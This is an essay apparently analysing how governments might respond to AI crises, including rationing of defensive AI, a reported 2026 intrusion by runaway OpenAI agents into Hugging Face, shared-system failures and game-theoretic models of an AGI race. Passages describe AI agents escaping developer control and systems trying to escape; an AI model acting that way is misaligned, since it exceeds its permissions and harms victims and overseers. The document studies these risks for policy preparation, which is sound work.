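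In a large cyberattack, the scarce supply might be defensive AI models that find and repair software flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Access to the most capable models is already uneven, and in June 2026 the US government briefly barred foreigners from using two of them. In an emergency, it could put American hospitals and power companies first, as it did with vaccine orders.

As an invented example, suppose 10,000 computer networks need repair, 4,000 of them in the United States, and American companies can repair 500 a day. If they work in random order, the average wait is ten days. If they repair American networks first, the average wait falls to four days in the United States and rises to 14 days everywhere else. Putting American networks first doesn't speed up repairs overall, and infected networks abroad can keep attacking American ones until they are repaired.

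Defensive AI should be easier to expand than vaccine production was. A company can copy a model at almost no cost and move computing capacity from other customers, and a fix for one hospital's software works in every hospital that uses the same software. The shortage might last weeks instead of a year. However, attackers can study a fix to learn what the flaw was, which gives companies a security reason to supply a few trusted users first. Countries with very few engineers to install fixes would probably wait longest, even if nobody discriminated against them.

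### Agents outside their developer's control

The July intrusion did limited damage, but similar agents could shut down hospitals or power grids in several countries. Governments would then need to know what the agents were doing and how to stop them. A country can share this information without losing it, so governments would have less to compete for than in a pandemic. Each government would also want to contain agents on its own territory regardless of what others did.

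The developer's home government might still gain by keeping quiet, as the Soviet government tried to do after Chernobyl. Silence would protect a valuable company and hide weaknesses from rivals. Silence is less likely to work if the victims keep good records, as Hugging Face did when it made its own count of the agents' actions. The essay on warning shots predicts disputes over who or what caused an AI disaster, though in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed fairly soon that the agents were its own.

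After an AI accident, investigators might know whose agents were involved but not why the agents acted as they did. *Will there be warning shots?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) compares AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the fire to a probable cause and change the design. AI developers train their models instead of designing them part by part, and when a model misbehaves, they usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. A treaty could require governments to warn each other of an accident, but it could not require a repair that nobody knows how to make.

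It is also unclear who could order a stop. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, points out that a few private companies decide what to build, what safeguards to use and when to release a model. States can regulate these companies, but a state has little direct power over them unless they or their data centres are on its territory. The negotiators of the 1986 nuclear conventions did not have this problem, because the Soviet state ran the Chernobyl reactor.

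Governments seem less ready for a loss of control over AI than for an attack. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) lists 65 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis, such as shutting down a model or coordinating with other countries, and rates 13 of them against a wide range of scenarios. Existing agencies could do part of the work in a biological or cyber attack, but much less in a loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a gap in any one of them could make the whole response fail. The researchers did the scoring themselves as a pilot, and they treat the results as tentative.

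### Failure of systems that many countries share

Many countries could come to depend on the same few AI providers for banking, health care and food distribution. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that if several providers failed at once, the systems that relied on them could collapse worldwide. A faulty update or a flaw common to several models might be enough to cause this, even without an attack.

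Working backup capacity would then be scarce. A government with a provider still running on its territory could tell that provider to serve domestic customers first. But the government would also have reason to help foreign customers, because the provider would want to keep their business and failures abroad would disrupt trade. The Federal Reserve had a similar motive for lending dollars abroad in 2008. Providers could agree in advance to serve one another's essential users during a failure, much as central banks have agreed to supply one another with currency through standing swap lines.

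The longer-term response might be less cooperative. Governments could require local data centres or a domestic model for hospitals, much as regulators pushed foreign banks to set up local subsidiaries after 2008. These rules would protect countries from a foreign failure or export ban, but would be expensive for small ones. Fewer governments would also have a reason to keep the shared systems reliable.

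Some global failures produce no international response. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The company withdrew the update within hours. As with WannaCry, the quick repair left governments little to negotiate about, and no treaty followed.

### A rival's sudden lead

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody, but a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within a year, the United States had created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and Congress had voted to spend large sums on science education. American politicians also began to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, though the United States turned out to be ahead.

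Cooperation came almost ten years after the launch of Sputnik, when the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit. The treaty left the United States and the Soviet Union free to race to the Moon.

An AI breakthrough in China or the United States could have the same effect, because only one country can be in the lead, however much AI is produced. *Racing Dynamics*, an unsigned online report, says that analysts called the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 an "AI Sputnik moment", although R1 depended on American hardware and only matched Western models.

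AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that two governments could disagree about who was ahead, and both might enter a confrontation expecting to win. If one feared the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, it might attack first, perhaps by sabotaging data centres. They see reasons to doubt this, since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and most officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But that disbelief would fade if one side's systems were visibly improving themselves. Taiwan, which China claims, adds to the risk because it supplies much of the world's advanced chips.

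A race of this intensity may not have started yet. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they worry that talk of a race could help cause one. They also note that the United States has allowed some advanced chips to be sold to China. But American officials restricted other forms of access to chips in November, so the evidence about the United States is mixed.

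A government that is behind has options besides racing and negotiating. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make itself more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, whatever the pace of progress. These measures could reduce the fear that drives a race, although a rival might see some of them as preparations for war.

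### Whether governments would draw the right lesson

Chesterman writes that major change in global institutions "requires crisis", and many supporters of AI regulation expect a warning shot to provide one. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would. They believe people could not recover if a superintelligent system turned against them, so any disaster that people survived would probably come from a weaker system. The public might then demand protection from weak systems and ignore the greater danger of superintelligence.

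A disaster could even speed up AI development. After a biological attack, AI companies might argue that the real danger was terrorists and that they needed to build better AI for defence as fast as possible. If the attackers had tricked a model into helping them, companies might say that a more intelligent model would have noticed. These arguments could be self-serving and still partly true, which would make them hard for a minister to dismiss during an emergency.

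Yudkowsky and Soares cite the response to COVID-19 as a precedent. Scientists still dispute whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the possibility alone should have ended research that makes viruses more dangerous, which few scientists do and which has brought little benefit. In August 2025 this research was continuing in most of the world, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. The dispute had also made the subject more partisan.

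Their other precedent, the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, suggests that the reaction could be harsh. The United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials had already wanted to. A small AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way if enough officials wanted one beforehand. This is close to Kingdon's account, in which solutions exist before the problems they are attached to. The effect of a small disaster would therefore depend heavily on who had prepared for it.

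They also predicted that when AI systems tried harder to escape, "it won't be news". They were wrong, since the July intrusion reached the Security Council. But the attention has not so far produced a binding rule, which fits their broader argument better than the hope that a shock would be enough to produce one.

The essay on warning shots reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It argues that most of its five conditions are missing for AI, above all an organisation with both technical expertise and the standing to bring governments together. It predicts that progress will come through narrow responses to small incidents, each of which could produce a tested procedure or a draft rule for use in the next incident.

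### What governments could prepare

Wilkinson and colleagues are more hopeful. They think binding agreement between the main AI powers is close to impossible in normal times, but that a crisis could weaken opposition for a while. Governments would have to do the slow work first, and the paper recommends several preparations:

- Draft treaties in separate parts that governments can adopt quickly, with agreed limits on unacceptable risks.
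- Give national AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis, with conditions set in advance and democratic oversight.
- Build the means to shut down models, distribute repairs and monitor computing hardware.
- Set up direct channels between governments and between technical experts.
- Have companies share information on failures through channels that governments trust.
- Plan how to explain a crisis to the public without causing panic or blaming the wrong party.

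These measures would provide several conditions that were missing in earlier failures, such as a capable organisation and a ready remedy. Drafts also helped at Bretton Woods and in the ozone talks. The US-China incident channel would begin to address the fourth item if the two governments staffed it.

But having a treaty drafted in advance would not make rivals want to sign it. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves write that the United States sees no reason to limit its AI industry by treaty and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training. A crisis might change the American position but not the Chinese one, since a frightened government may guard its secrets more closely. The treaty would therefore need a way to check compliance without exposing the models.

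Emergency powers can help build international institutions or drive states apart. The June directive showed that a government able to shut down a dangerous model immediately can cut off foreign users just as quickly. These powers would be safer for other countries if governments had to give notice and set an end date for restrictions.

Another danger is that governments prepare for the wrong crisis. Mengesha and colleagues note that pandemic influenza topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but that the plans for it did not account for a disease that people could spread without symptoms. They suggest preparing capabilities that are useful in many scenarios. In their pilot, joint international action and the ability to mobilise institutions quickly ranked near the top under most of the priorities a government might choose. When they counted only measures decisive enough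 to stop a crisis, containing deployed models ranked first.

### The suicide region

Even well-prepared governments might not want to stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two countries to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. The country that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise a disaster costs each country *D*. In the simplest version the other country, the follower, gets none of the prize:

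leader's payoff = π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower's payoff = −(1 − π)*D*

A country prefers to lead when the first payoff is larger than the second. Subtracting one from the other leaves

π*V* − *I*

The harm from a disaster cancels out because the follower suffers it too. A country therefore deploys once *V* is greater than *I*/π, however terrible a disaster would be. But deploying has a positive expected value only when *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. When *V* is between these two values, a country deploys although it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more by following. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and a worse disaster makes it wider.

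In nuclear deterrence, the prospect of destruction gives a country a reason to wait, because deciding against a first strike may well keep the peace. But in Tan's race, waiting does not stop the rival from deploying. In his view, a warning shot that convinces both countries that a disaster would be worse than they thought changes nothing unless it leads governments to change the payoffs.

The algebra is correct, but it compares leading only with following, so it assumes that somebody will deploy. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, allows both countries to hold back. According to Tan, they find that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from an unsafe system exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes a decision made before the race begins, while his assumes the race is already under way.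 *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding shared risks such as misuse to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

### A race with the option to halt

A small example shows how much depends on that option. Suppose winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, and a halt by both countries is worth 40 to each. If either or both race, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that hurts both equally. If both race, each is equally likely to win. When disaster costs 200, a country that races alone expects

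0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70

The expected payoff is −20 for the country left behind and 0.9 × 50 − 20 = 25 for each country in a two-sided race. The second column of results shows the same calculation for a disaster that causes a loss of 1,000.

| What the two countries do | Disaster costs 200 | Disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 40 each | 40 each |
| Only one races: the racer | 70 | −10 |
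| Only one races: the other country | −20 | −100 |
| Both race | 25 each | −55 each |

At a cost of 200, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A country does better by racing whether its rival halts (70 rather than 40) or races (25 rather than −20), so both race and get 25 each, when they would have got 40 each by halting. At a cost of 1,000, it is an assurance game. A country still does better by racing if its rival races, but if its rival halts, it gets 40 by halting and −10 by racing.

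The gap between leading and following is 90 in both columns, as Tan's argument predicts, so fear of disaster never persuades a country to stop while its rival races on. The higher cost does make a mutual halt stable once it exists. This happens when disaster costs more than 500, because a country racing alone then expects less than 40. A halt also becomes stable if the cost stays at 200 but both governments come to believe that the chance of disaster is above 20 percent. A warning shot could therefore matter a great deal if it changed both governments' estimates and they had some way to stop together.

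The countries would need some trust in each other, but not complete trust. If the loss is 1,000, a country should halt when it thinks its rival is at least 47 percent likely to halt too. If the loss is 600, that threshold rises to 82 percent. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue on similar grounds that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. They reason that a system powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed rival would also threaten its maker if the maker lost control of it. They conclude that states could avoid the race by agreeing on ways to verify that nobody has a superintelligence project.

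### What breaks the halt

The example assumes that both countries see the risk in the same way. Suppose instead that each puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent for its own system and 10 percent for its rival's. At a cost of 1,000, a lone racer now expects

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

This is more than the 40 from a halt, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. The gap between leading and following also grows from 90 to 145. Most of the increase is what Tan calls the "saviour premium", the value a country places on keeping a more careless rival from deploying first. In his model this premium rises with the cost of disaster, so a warning shot could make each side rush to deploy before a rival it considers more careless. The example is a little more encouraging, since a halt becomes stable again once disaster costs more than 1,100, but not if a government believes its own system carries no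 risk.

Fear of losing can do nearly as much damage. If a government regards defeat as being as bad as a disaster with a loss of 1,000, a mutual halt is still its best outcome. But for halting to be worthwhile, it now has to be 91 percent sure that its rival will halt too, instead of 47 percent. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison of this preference to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

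Verification can sometimes provide that confidence. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while both countries are far from success. But if they were close, monitoring would show the slower country that it was about to lose, and it might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. A halt would have to begin before either country got that close, and inspectors would have to detect cheating early enough for others to respond.

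Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could manage this because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI. That looks doubtful after 2026, when the models that worried governments most were versions of commercial products. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually let developers build such systems on widely available hardware. They consider joint safety research more feasible than a halt, because whoever deployed first would then know more about doing so safely.

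The case for restraint is stronger if racing makes disaster more likely. Tan assumes in the example that waiting does not affect the chance of disaster, but a close competitor gives a country reason to cut corners. If a two-sided race raised the chance from 10 to 15 percent, and disaster meant a loss of 1,000, each racer would expect −107.5, whereas a country that dropped out would expect −100. It would then do better to stop even if its rival continued. The loss from disaster cancels out of the comparison only if racing does not make disaster more likely.

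Governments could also require the winner to share the prize. In the example, a halt would become stable if the loser received more than a third of it, even when the loss from disaster is only 200. Tan proposes such sharing, along with a large deposit that a developer would forfeit if it deployed a system without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice each country's loss in a disaster to remove the suicide region completely, and he concedes that nobody could pay that if the disaster were global ruin. A smaller deposit would still help. Both measures need a government that can enforce them on the leader, and no such government exists internationally.

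### Treaty time and AI time

Governments would also have to reach any agreement in time. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. The last column applies that forecast to the time governments took in earlier cases.

| Start | Result | Time taken | Usual time for as much technical change |
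|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two conventions, September 1986 | 5 months | 4 years |
| Report of the ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 months | 23 years |
| Decision to negotiate on pandemics, December 2021 | Pandemic Agreement adopted, May 2025 | 41 months | 34 years |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 | No treaty | 12 years so far | 120 years |

The forecast may be far too high, but events in 2026 moved fast enough to cause trouble. When Wilkinson and colleagues published their paper in March, loss of control over an AI system was a future scenario. By mid-July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In between, WHO members gave themselves another year to finish one annex.

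Domestic laws have also struggled to keep up with the technology. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Chesterman describes the rush to cover such systems before the law was adopted in 2024. Political interest can change even faster than the technology. Governments met at Bletchley Park in 2023 to discuss AI safety, but by the 2025 summit they had replaced "safety" with "action" in the event's name, and many participants thought it resembled a trade show.

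Governments can narrow the gap by asking for less, as they did after Chernobyl, or by making rules that are easy to update, as in the Montreal Protocol. An AI agreement could let members update a list of dangerous capabilities on expert advice. It would also stay current longer if it regulated chip factories and large data centres, which take years to build, instead of particular models. But states give up more control when they agree to future rules in advance, and the United States has been reluctant to accept even existing rules.

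### The likelier pattern for each crisis

After an AI-assisted biological attack, governments would most likely ban exports and compete for vaccines again. Nothing now in force would stop them, and suspicion about who was responsible would worsen the conflict. The outcome could be better if the pandemic annex had already taken effect and firmly required countries to allow the export of the WHO's share of vaccines, or if health officials contained the outbreak before supplies ran short. A later ban on AI help with biological weapons is quite plausible, since governments would give up little by agreeing to it.

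A cyberattack would probably lead to a shorter scramble. If companies could expand their defences within weeks, the United States might protect its own networks and its allies' first and then help others. But if computing capacity stayed scarce for months, defensive AI would be rationed much as vaccines were, and the countries that had to wait longest would have good reason to build their own systems.

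Harm by runaway agents offers the best chance of a new institution, probably a narrow agreement on warnings and assistance. This assumes that the agents hurt several countries and that records quickly show it was an accident. The chance is better if both the United States and China are among the countries hurt. If the agents came from one of the two and hurt only the other, the victim might well mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate.

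If shared AI systems failed, the provider's home government would probably help foreign users out of self-interest, and agreements on backup capacity could follow. If that government instead cut foreign users off, other countries would move essential services to domestic systems as fast as they could afford to. Some would do so even if it helped.

A rival's sudden lead is the most likely of these crises to drive states apart. The country that fell behind would probably spend more, share less and tighten its export controls, as happened after Sputnik. A halt is possible only if both governments believe their own systems could cause a disaster and can verify each other's restraint before either is close to winning.
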